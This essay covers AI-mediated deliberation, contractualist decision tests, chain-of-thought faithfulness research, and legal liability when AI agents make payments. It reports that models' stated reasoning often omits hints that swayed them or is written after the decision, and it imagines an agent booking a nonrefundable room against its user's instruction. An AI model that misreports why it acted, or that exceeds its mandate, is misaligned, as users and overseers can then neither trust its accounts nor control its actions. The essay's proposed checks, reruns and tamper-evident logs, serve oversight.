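Jürgen Habermas argues that people have to find acceptable reasons by talking to one another. *Deliberation as a condition for meaningful participation in health and healthcare research* describes deliberation in his sense as a process in which participants question claims, ask for reasons and revise their interpretations together. Under his ideal conditions, the group excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution, everyone has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and nobody is under pressure.

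Agents can question one another's claims, but if Chi's agent makes a good point about scaffolding, Ben isn't there to hear it, and his agent can only guess whether it would have changed his mind. *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, which applies Habermas's ideas to medical software, treats the people affected as the ones entitled to present their own interests. On that view, a debate between agents can at best help prepare for a debate between the people themselves.

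### Scanlon's test and the roof

One person, or one program, can apply T. M. Scanlon's test alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his formula, on which an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles for general conduct that no one could reasonably reject. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, list three conditions that an objection to a principle must meet:

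- It is personal, so it concerns effects on people and not, for example, the beauty of the building.
- It is individual, so nobody can add up several people's smaller complaints.
- It is generic, so anyone in the same position could raise it.

The test is comparative. Ben can reasonably reject a principle if an alternative would give nobody else an objection as strong as his. The owners might consider these three:

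| Principle | Strongest objection |
|---|---|
| The majority chooses the repair and everyone pays equally | Someone with little in savings could go into debt |
| The owners choose the cheapest repair if any of them can't afford more | Someone under the leak could have a damp bedroom every few years |
| The owners choose the lasting repair, and those who gain more or can afford more pay more | Someone pays more than an equal share |

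If Ana and Chi can afford to pay extra, Ben can reject the first principle and Ana can reject the second, but the third passes the test. So the test rules out a majority vote that leaves Ben with a $10,000 bill.

It is much less helpful in setting the shares. Ana could pay $16,000, Chi $9,000 and Ben $5,000, or Ana could pay $14,000 and Ben $7,000, with Chi's share unchanged. Losing $2,000 hurts Ben more than Ana, but if that always settled the matter, his share would fall to nothing, and the others could object that he was getting a roof for free. At some point before that, it becomes too hard to tell whose objection is stronger. The answer also depends on how much detail the owners include about Ben's position. He has a strong objection if they describe him as someone with little in savings, but he may not if they add that he spent his savings on a boat.

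The ban on adding up people's losses causes a different problem. Suppose the contractor can put a noisy pump beside Chi's tenant, who would lose ten nights' sleep, or beside the house next door, where eight people would lose eight nights each. The tenant has the strongest single objection, so the pump goes next door and people lose 64 nights' sleep in total instead of 10. Parfit (2003), in *Justifiability to each person*, argued that the ban creates serious difficulties and could lead to fewer lives saved in some rescue cases.

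One repair is to let people combine their claims only if each claim is close in strength to the strongest one against them. The eight neighbours would then win, but eight people who each lost five minutes would not. But van Gils (2019) concluded that every version of this repair works only if at most two groups compete. Ana, Ben, Chi and the tenant could easily form four competing groups.

Marcos-Vidal and colleagues turn the test into a procedure for software. Each argument for or against an action contains one person's reason, based on one value, such as Ben's financial security. The program drops reasons too weak to matter to the person concerned. A stronger argument can defeat a weaker one, but the number of arguments makes no difference. Such a program could show Ben which objection defeated his. Someone still has to supply the strength of each reason, and if the agents do, they again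 have an incentive to exaggerate.

### How the Habermas Machine drafts a shared statement

The Habermas Machine, the AI mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment, comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether the UK should lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members, and a round took about 15 minutes:

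1. Each person spent five minutes writing a private opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. One language model drafted possible group statements. Another predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select the drafts that people would see. The participants then ranked these drafts themselves.
3. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winning draft.
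4. The machine wrote revised statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the winning draft, and the participants ranked these too.
5. The participants chose between the winning draft and the winning revision.

In total, 5,734 adults in the UK took part in the experiments. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

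The human mediators were not professionals and had no critique round, so the study can't show whether a person would have used criticism equally well. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. But the panel's ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the opinions, or on whether they included the minority's view.

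The critiques improved the statements. In the three main sets of groups, between 64 and 68 per cent of choices favoured the revision. People might have preferred the revisions only because they had worked on them, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine sometimes didn't receive them. Participants ranked the statements higher when the machine had used their critiques.

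To measure how minorities were treated, Tessler and colleagues used a program to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The researchers think the first draft tends to appeal to the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it.

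However, people's own positions moved more towards the majority than the minority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Average agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, so the mediation itself had some effect.

Giving the minority extra weight in the wording also doesn't answer its reasons. A statement that "some owners worry about the cost" would be closer to Ben's side, but it wouldn't tell him why the new roof won.

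### What the developers now expect from AI mediation

Habermas wanted people to question one another, but participants using the Habermas Machine communicate only with it. *Computation and Deliberation*, a critique in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistical results but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

Several of the developers accept much of this in a later assessment, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that private mediation lets people be candid without fear of being judged, but gives them little chance to build trust or empathy. That loss may not matter much to strangers who will never meet again, but it may matter more to Ana, Ben and Chi, who will pass one another on the stairs for years.

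The machine writes a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needs several minutes. It is also predicted to handle large groups, but the experiments had at most five participants per group. For a town meeting of 1,000 people, the paper suggests 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the results. People could inspect the statements at every level, which would be much easier than checking whether one text fairly reflects 1,000 opinions.

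This design could drop a scattered minority's concerns at the first level. Suppose 100 of the residents are tenants who worry about night-time noise, and each table has one. If every table leaves out its tenant's concern, it never reaches the clusters, even though a tenth of the town shares it. Seating some tenants together, or comparing the final statement with the original opinions, would reduce the risk.

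Tessler and colleagues also warn that the model may misread people who write in non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. They suggest showing participants the rankings it predicts for them so they can correct mistakes. The machine doesn't check facts, and it relies on people to give sincere opinions. Nobody knows whether they would do so when a real political decision was at stake. The researchers therefore treat the machine's statements as proposals that people can revise or reject, not as binding policy.

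Success with private mediation may not carry over to live group discussions, where Parisi and colleagues found no significant improvement in agreement.

### Showing people why others disagreed

People often have to live with decisions they voted against. Political scientists call their acceptance of such decisions losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether losers' consent increases when people can see and hear the experiences behind other people's views.

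In the April 2026 study, 181 participants in the United States voted on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to a 45-minute voice interview with an AI about their lives and views. Separately, they randomly assigned about half to see a display of other participants, arranged by how strongly a model predicted they would support the proposal. Those who saw the display had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, where they could read interview excerpts and listen to recordings.

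| | Saw the display | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Had the interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Everyone then learned that each decision had gone against them. The effects of the display below are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling they had learned about the topic | 0.93 | below 0.001 |
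| Understanding of the decision | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policy itself | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People who saw the display also rated others as more rational and more worthy of respect, but they were not consistently more curious about them or more willing to engage with them. In follow-up interviews, some wanted to continue the conversation, while one feared it wouldn't end well for either side. Hearing about a stranger's life can help someone understand the stranger's opinion and also see more clearly how far it is from their own.

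The large effects on trust and learning apply to people who had not been interviewed. For those who had, the study's estimates imply an effect on trust of only about 0.18 (0.71 minus 0.53) and on learning of about 0.21. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. This matters for personal agents because they would presumably interview everyone they represent. However, the interview itself made people feel more heard.

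The baseline was weak because people without the display saw little more than the result and a line about the majority. Even some who had seen the display wanted more. One participant rejected the explanation that most people had supported a proposal, saying "That's not a reason".

The researchers also staged the decisions, choosing which profiles to show so that the apparent majority would oppose each participant. That was a sensible way to study losing, but it means the display increased trust in results that didn't come from a real count. Someone running an unfair procedure could use the same display to win people over, so greater trust is weak evidence that people received the real reasons.

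### Whether the stated reason is the actual reason

A language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the note. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which tested 12 models with downloadable weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method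 predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

These percentages aren't directly comparable. As the title of *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) suggests, the score depends partly on the method, including the classifier used to detect whether reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that models can keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. An agent that has to calculate 20 monthly instalments may well depend on its written steps. But an agent could agree to a new roof without needing any written steps, and the reasons it gives Ben in the morning may have been written hours after it made the decision.

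A simple way to check an alleged reason is to change it and see whether the decision changes. Another paper called *Position*, on making language models more consistent with themselves, describes a version of this check for chains of thought. Researchers alter the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation, run the model again and compare its behaviour with what the explanation implied.

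Suppose Ben's agent tells him it conceded because the contractor's quote was about to expire. To check this, someone can rerun that step 20 times with the original deadline and 20 times with a deadline a month away. If the agent concedes 18 times with the original deadline and 3 times with the later one, the deadline mattered. If the agent still concedes 17 times with the later deadline, the deadline probably didn't matter. Each version has to be run many times because the same model can respond differently to the same messages.

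Removing a reason the agent gave may change nothing even if that reason mattered. For example, the deadline and Ana's offer to pay more may each have been enough to make the agent concede, so the tester should also try removing both. The tester could also change things the agent didn't mention, such as a commission for its provider or the order in which the agents spoke. A reason can pass the check and still show that the agent represented someone poorly, as when Ben's agent truthfully reports that it gave in because Ana's agent wrote longer messages.

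### What an agent needs to give and demand accounts

Such a rerun requires a record of the information the agent had when it decided. Cranefield and Oren call the record of a task its trace. It should contain the relevant facts at each decision point, the options the agent considered, the one it chose and why, and what happened next. The agent has to plan this record before it starts, because it can't reconstruct facts it never saved. It is hard to predict which facts will matter, and a trace can contain other people's private information.

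Cranefield and Oren propose that the agent select a shorter account that suits the person and the question, then add detail as the conversation continues. Almost nobody in Ben's position would be satisfied with the whole trace. The person needs to be able to ask why something happened and what would have happened if a fact, a rule or the agent's method had been different.

Their main example is an imaginary earthquake rescue. A delivery robot makes way for a more urgent rescue, meets an obstacle missing from its map, and arrives hours late. The human operator asks why it didn't request a new aerial survey. The robot answers that its rules allow a request only if the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator shortens the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the supplies. Without the follow-up question, the operator would have blamed the obstacle and left the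 rule unchanged.

An agent that asks others to explain their results has to recognise when a result is bad enough to question. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes and the trip takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even though 20 was possible. If it takes 31, the agent has to decide whether an inquiry is likely to be worth the effort, which might depend on whether the passenger missed a flight. If the agent does inquire, it has to judge the driver's answer, without accepting bad luck as an excuse for everything, and choose a remedy.

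Remedies can do harm as well. In the earthquake story, the operator also postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so they can fly more often, and several later break down. Cranefield and Oren worry that each inquiry will add another layer of procedure for everyone, even though only one agent had a problem.

Most of this is a research agenda, not a working system. An agent that asks other agents to explain their actions could still be useful to Ben, because he is unlikely to question Ana's agent himself in the middle of the night.

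### A model account of the roof decision

Suppose Ben's agent has provisionally agreed to the new roof, with Ben paying $5,000, but nobody has signed a contract. The agent could send him this account and make the trace available if he wants more detail.

| Part | What Ben receives |
|---|---|
| Options considered | The patch at $2,000 each. The new roof at $10,000 each. The new roof with Ben paying $5,000 over 20 months. |
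| Concessions | The agent gave up the patch and provisionally went $2,000 over Ben's limit. In return, his share of the new roof fell from $10,000 to $5,000. It told the others that he would need instalments, but not how much he has in the bank. |
| Deciding reason | Ana and Chi had enough votes to impose the new roof at $10,000 each. In 20 reruns without that threat, the agent held out for the patch 17 times. |
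| Uncertainty | Ana and Chi may have been bluffing. The agent doesn't know whether Ben can spare $250 a month. The contractor hasn't confirmed how long a patch would last. |
| Route of challenge | Ben can reject the deal until 6 p.m. on Friday. He can ask what-if questions, or ask a named person at the provider to review the agent's conduct. |

Ben can use the rejected options to judge whether $5,000 is a good result. The uncertainty entry lists the facts only he can supply, and he may know at once that $250 a month is too much. The deadline matters most because it falls before anyone signs. If his agent had already signed, the account would have to include the fact that the agent had exceeded its authority and instructions for seeking a remedy.

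The justification to everyone affected should be a separate text that leaves out Ben's limit and the agents' tactics. It could explain that the owners chose the new roof because repeated patches would leave the top flat at risk of leaks, and that Ana pays the most because she gains the most. It should also address the interests that were outweighed. Ben wanted the cheaper repair, so the owners reduced his share and let him pay in instalments. Chi's tenant will have weeks of noise, so the text should tell her the working hours and how to ask for different ones before Friday.

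The owners should be prepared to apply the same reasons again. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) describes how a judge's reasons guide the people who decide later cases. If the boiler fails next year and this time Chi can't afford an equal share, he can cite the decision about the roof and ask to pay in instalments too.

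## Proof of authority, records and liability

A clear account of a decision doesn't help much if the agent has already spent the money. Suppose Ana has to move out for five nights in April while the contractor replaces the roof. She tells her agent to book a refundable hotel room near her office for no more than $900. The hotel's booking agent offers $60 off for a nonrefundable room. Ana's agent accepts and charges $840 to her credit card. It also books the wrong week, because it took the dates from an old email. Ana notices three days later, and the hotel refuses to refund her.

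Nobody stole Ana's card, and the hotel is ready to provide the room her agent ordered. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a family holiday that goes wrong in a similar way. Wagman, the founder of the company Integria AI, argues that existing procedures for disputed payments don't clearly establish who should bear the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault.

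### Checking an agent's permission

Before the hotel takes the booking, it wants to know that Ana is a real customer, which company operates her agent, and what she has allowed the agent to do. If the agent logs in with her password, the hotel can't reliably learn any of this, because it can't tell the agent from Ana.

A digital credential can supply each of these facts separately. A typical design would work like this:

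1. Ana proves her identity to a company that the hotel already trusts, such as her card issuer.
2. The agent's operator gives the agent a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with a matching public key.
3. Ana approves a mandate for one hotel booking of up to $900, valid until 6 p.m. on Friday. The card issuer signs the mandate and ties it to the agent's key.
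4. The agent sends the mandate to the hotel and signs its order.
5. The hotel checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry time, and asks the issuer whether Ana has withdrawn her permission.

A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the key, but one who has both can use it until it expires or Ana revokes it. Revocation works only if merchants check for it, so the expiry time is a useful backup. If a mandate lasts 30 days and a merchant never checks, the thief could keep using it there for up to 30 days after Ana revokes it.

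A mandate that lasts ten minutes is much safer, but the agent has to keep renewing it. The issuer then learns more about when and where the agent is shopping, and purchases stop whenever the issuer's system is down.

The hotel could also learn Ana's spending limit. If its agent can see that she would pay up to $900, it has little reason to offer her a room for $840. The card issuer could check the limit itself and tell the hotel only whether the price is acceptable, but the hotel might still work out the limit by submitting several prices.

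### Payment protocols and NIST's standards

Companies have started to build parts of this system. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. Wagman explains that it uses signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which focuses on the agent's identity. Agents sign their requests so that a merchant can tell an approved shopping agent from other automated traffic.

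OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026. Its agents can pay merchants, but the user has to approve every purchase. Wagman calls an agent with this restriction "a faster checkout button" and expects the restriction to disappear. Removing it would make sense for cheap goods that Ana can return. But if she had been asked to approve the nonrefundable room, she could have checked the dates and avoided losing $840.

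NIST, the US standards body, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a concept paper on identifying agents, authorising them and recording what they do. The paper was mainly about how organisations could adapt existing login and access standards. The initiative didn't create a credential that hotels must accept, and NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

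A better credential wouldn't have solved all of Ana's problems. Wagman points out that a signature can prove what a user authorised, but not that the agent understood her preferences, acted in her interest or was free of outside incentives. Most permissions cover only price, timing and the type of product. Wagman wants mandates to include conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me".

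If Ana's mandate had contained that condition in a form the hotel's software could read, the hotel could have refused to sell her agent the room. The wrong week is a harder problem. If the agent had copied the old dates into the mandate and Ana had signed it without noticing, her signature would be evidence that she had asked for the wrong week.

### What a log can prove

Once Ana complains, the dispute depends on the records. The table shows how far a detailed log of the agent's work would help.

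| Question | What the log can show | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent accept a nonrefundable room? | The signed offer and acceptance, with times | Very little |
| Did Ana ask for a refundable one? | Her words, and the mandate based on them | Whether she meant it as a firm condition |
| Why did the agent choose the wrong week? | Which emails it opened | Whether it overlooked the newer email or misunderstood it |
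| Did a commission affect the choice? | That the provider earned one | Whether the agent would have chosen differently without it |

The provider usually keeps the log, and may not want Ana to win. One protection is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If the provider later alters entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate entry 41's. The provider could recalculate all the later hashes too, so Ana or the hotel needs to keep a copy of a recent one. If the hashes match, that proves only that nobody has changed the earlier entries since the copy was made, not that the software recorded everything or recorded it correctly.

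Ana might also need her own log to dispute a bank's records. Under Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (updated March 2026), customers agree to presume that the bank's records of their instructions are accurate, and those records are binding unless there is a "manifest error".

These logs intrude considerably on privacy. To explain one booking, the log has to include the contractor's emails, Ana's calendar, the location of her office, and the week when her flat will be empty. A year of such logs would be a fairly complete record of her daily life, and would include details about people who never agreed to be recorded.

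Deleting logs quickly would protect everyone's privacy, but the incident record that Vogel cites suggests that problems can take months to discover. If Ana's provider deleted its logs after 30 days, it could destroy evidence before anyone knew they needed it. A compromise would be to encrypt the log so that only Ana can read it, give the hotel and the provider only the hashes, and have her reveal the relevant entries if there is a dispute. But she would lose her evidence if she lost her key, and the provider would find it harder to spot errors that affect many users.

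### Whether the booking binds Ana

Agency law distinguishes two kinds of authority to act for someone else. Representatives have actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to act. They have apparent authority if something the principal has said or done leads the counterparty to reasonably believe they are authorised.

Suppose Ana had told the hotel that her cousin handles her travel, but had privately told the cousin to book only refundable rooms. If the cousin booked a nonrefundable one, Ana would probably have to pay for it, because the hotel had good reason to think the cousin was allowed to book it. If the hotel had known about the restriction, it couldn't have relied on this apparent authority.

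Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, agency arises when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents (quoted in Kolt, 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). An AI agent doesn't meet this definition, because software isn't a legal person and can't give legal consent. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in unexpected ways. US laws on electronic transactions allow software to form a contract that no human has reviewed.

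A court would therefore probably start by treating the booking as Ana's own. This could leave her worse off than if her cousin had made it, because a person can't exceed her own authority. A court could avoid this by applying the rules on apparent authority by analogy. A readable mandate would then have legal value too, since a hotel that had received the condition "refundable only" couldn't reasonably believe that Ana had agreed to anything else.

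She might also rely on the law of mistake. Courts can sometimes cancel a contract if one party made a serious mistake and the other knew or should have known about it. If Ana's agent had asked for a refundable room before it accepted the discount, the hotel might have had reason to suspect a mistake. But the hotel had no way of knowing that she needed the room a week later.

Even if the contract binds her, someone else may have to compensate her.

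| Party | When it may have to bear the loss |
|---|---|
| Ana, the user | She gave the wrong instructions, or nobody else has a duty to compensate her |
| The developer | It carelessly released a faulty model, and the law allows a claim for financial loss |
| The deployer | It broke a promise to Ana, misled her about what the agent could do, or carelessly left out a safeguard |
| The hotel, as merchant | It described the room misleadingly, ignored a limit it knew about, or didn't provide the room |

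Merchants can also be liable for what their own software tells customers. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline didn't want to offer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The hotel could use the same reasoning to argue that Ana should have to answer for her agent, as Air Canada has to answer for its chatbot. The comparison is a little unfair to her, because Air Canada could test and correct its software, while Ana could only give hers instructions. This difference is a reason to let her recover the money from her provider, but not necessarily from the hotel.

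### Legal duties or limits in the software

People who employ a human representative can reward good work, monitor what the representative does, and go to court if something goes wrong. Kolt doubts that these methods will be enough for AI agents, because agents make decisions that people can't interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale.

Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months on a retail website. It is unclear whether the agent may choose any website, when it should ask for the user's consent, and whether it may pass some of the work to other agents. Kolt argues that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents inclusive and their activities visible, and to assign liability for harm.

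Desai and Riedl are more optimistic because they use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to avoid and goals for them to meet, rather than applying it directly to software. Their solution relies partly on the application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. An agent can send the hotel's server any request, but the server carries out only those its designers have allowed.

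Desai and Riedl discuss the fear that an agent ordering from Domino's might ask for a thousand pizzas. The shop could limit online orders to 20 pizzas, and its server would reject anything larger. That is arguably more reliable than threatening a human assistant with dismissal. They also rely on training that aligns a model with people's values, and on explanations that help users prevent or reverse an agent's actions.

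Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt less than it seems. They accept that fast agents might make more mistakes than people, and more serious ones. They also think that computer science has neglected the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest. Kolt wants new technical infrastructure as well as new law.

Whether APIs are enough depends largely on whether someone can define the harmful action in advance. Ana's card issuer can block a payment over $900, and the hotel can reject a request for 31 February, but a request for five nights in the wrong week is valid. APIs also work less well when agents don't use them. Kolt gives the example of Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025 that types, clicks and scrolls in a browser much as a person does.

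So Desai and Riedl have a strong case on enforcing the limits of an agent's authority. Kolt's doubts apply more to errors of judgement within those limits, and someone still has to bear the losses from those errors.

### What US banks' terms said in November 2026

Several US banks have tried to settle this question through their contracts. They introduced new terms soon after CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October that banks had detected personal AI agents inside customers' accounts.

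Wells Fargo's updated online access agreement took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says the bank may treat requests from a third-party AI tool as if they came directly from the customer. Customers are responsible for managing the tool's access, and the bank can block it. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes stronger wording from the agreement itself, under which customers use an AI agent "AT YOUR OWN RISK" and the bank regards the agent's transactions as authorised "without further verification".

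The bank already had a similar rule for human representatives. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) covers any person with "actual or apparent" authority over an account. It makes the customer solely responsible for that person's transactions, "including those you did not want or intend", unless the law prohibits this. The November change applies much the same rule to software, which didn't clearly fit the old definition because it isn't a person.

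Inteligencia (2026), in *AI Agent Liability*, summarises a report by TechCrunch on other banks:

| Bank | Reported position |
|---|---|
| Citi | Customers are responsible for activity through third-party AI tools, even if someone hacks the tool. Citi's own agents are exempt. |
| PNC | It changed its terms in November to make customers responsible. |
| Citizens | It emailed customers a similar warning. |
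| JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America | They announced similar policies in October. |

The banks said they wouldn't reverse transactions that automated assistants had initiated, whether or not those were mistakes.

Banks have a reasonable case when an agent misunderstands its user. Ana's bank never saw her instructions, so it couldn't have known she wanted a refundable room. Their case is weaker when a thief takes over the agent, because banks have long experience detecting unusual payments. Citi's exemption also gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's agent, even if another company's agent would serve them better. Citi could reply that it can test and control its own software.

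Federal law limits these terms. For bank transfers and debit cards, customers who promptly report a lost or stolen card or login generally lose no more than $50 to unauthorised transfers, and a bank can't remove this protection by contract. But the law doesn't count a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. A bank could argue that an AI agent is like a person who was given the login, or that it is just the customer's tool. Neither argument works well if a stranger steals the login from the agent, so Citi's reported rule on hacking may be the easiest to challenge.

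In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers. A finding against the banks might not help Ana, because she gave her agent permission to pay.

Customers may also have trouble getting a court to hear their case. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* (2026), effective from 19 October, has an arbitration clause and a class-action waiver. Consumer groups condemned the clause in May for blocking customers' access to the courts, according to a letter on the National Consumer Law Center's website (NCLC, 2026). Wells Fargo's May agreement has a similar clause and waiver. Customers with the same small loss would therefore have to bring separate claims, and few would do so for $840.

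### Financial loss under the EU's product liability rules

The EU has taken a different approach, but it wouldn't help Ana either. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and therefore AI agents, but excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

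Under the directive, people who suffer harm have to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability by contract.

However, the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that a defect in the agent caused each problem.

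| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Books the wrong week and loses Ana $840 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Gives her address to a stranger | No, because a privacy breach alone isn't enough |
| Permanently deletes her family photos | Yes, because it covers the loss of data that people don't use for work |
| Leaves a heater on and starts a fire in her flat | Yes, because it covers damage to property |

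Financial loss is excluded only when it is the sole harm. If the fire injured Ana, she could also claim the wages she lost while recovering.

For the hotel booking, she would have to rely on her contract with the provider, consumer law or other national rules. The directive doesn't prevent such claims. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. US product liability law also generally excludes purely financial losses.

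An agent that shops and bargains will mostly cause losses the directive doesn't cover. The directive therefore gives its makers a strong reason to prevent fires and lost photos, but much less reason to prevent bad deals.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published a proof that there may be no legitimate way to divide responsibility for some outcomes. It concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For each type of outcome, an accountability framework gives every participant a share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga require these shares to meet four conditions, or axioms:

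- **Attributability:** Only participants whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** Nobody's share can be greater than the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** At least one participant's share must reach a set minimum.
- **Completeness:** The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem also needs a measure of autonomy. Each AI agent gets two scores from 0 to 1, one for how far it acts outside human approval and one for how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's. Multiplying them gives the agent's compound autonomy. Λ is the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops. If the smallest loop has n members, no framework can meet all four conditions when

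Λ > 1 − 1/n

The threshold on the right is the Accountability Horizon. The proof considers an outcome that only the members of the smallest loop can affect, so the first axiom excludes everyone else. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that, in their model, no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. The second axiom therefore limits each member's share to 1 − Λ and their total to n(1 − Λ). If that limit is less than 1, the shares can't meet the completeness condition.

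Suppose Ana, her agent and the hotel's agent form a loop of three, so the threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67. If both AI agents score 0.9 on both measures, Λ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is above the threshold. Each share can then be at most 0.19, so the three shares add up to at most 0.57, and at least 43 per cent of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that better audits and more transparency can't solve this problem if the agents keep the same autonomy, but reducing autonomy could. If Ana's agent had to ask for approval more often and its first score fell to 0.45, Λ would be about 0.41, well below the threshold. The researchers also tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, and the results matched its predictions. This only checks the mathematics, because the simulated groups follow the same model.

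The foreseeability bound is hard to reconcile with ordinary law. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting someone on the way home, and hits someone. Read literally, the axiom limits the driver's share of responsibility to 0.001. If nobody else could have predicted the accident any better, the shares can't add up to 1, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. Courts instead ask whether the accident was the kind of harm that makes drunk driving dangerous, which it clearly was.

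Several common legal rules also conflict with the axioms if a duty to pay counts as a share of responsibility.

| Rule | Conflict with the axioms |
|---|---|
| An employer pays for an employee's careless work | The employer may owe everything without having been able to predict the accident |
| An insurer pays for a customer's loss | The insurer did nothing to cause it |
| Each of several wrongdoers owes the full amount until the victim has been paid | Their shares add up to more than 1 |
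| The victim bears the loss because nobody else is liable | No share may reach the minimum |

These rules are possible because the law can decide who pays without first dividing up the blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga's model also allows this, because it has a separate "remedy function" for what each participant owes, and none of the four axioms restricts that function. A law could require Ana's provider to pay the whole $840 even if 43 per cent of the responsibility belonged to no one. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention a precedent for sharing accountability, the rule that makes each wrongdoer liable for the full amount.

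The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for a system that makes people pay in proportion to what they could have predicted. It gives lawmakers some reason to decide in advance who pays.

### Who pays and who prevents the next mistake

Wagman suggests assigning each loss to the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. The card industry did something similar when it introduced chips. Shops and banks that hadn't adopted them had to bear certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave them a good reason to upgrade.

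Lawmakers could apply this idea to agents in several ways.

| Approach | Who pays for Ana's loss? | Who has a reason to prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The provider, even if it was careful | The provider, if customers make claims |
| Negligence | The provider, but only if Ana proves it was careless | The provider, if customers can find the evidence and afford to use it |
| Insurance | The insurer, out of the premiums | Whoever pays the premiums, if mistakes raise them |
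| Incident reporting | Nobody new, so Ana unless another rule applies | Any company that wants to avoid bad publicity or regulation |

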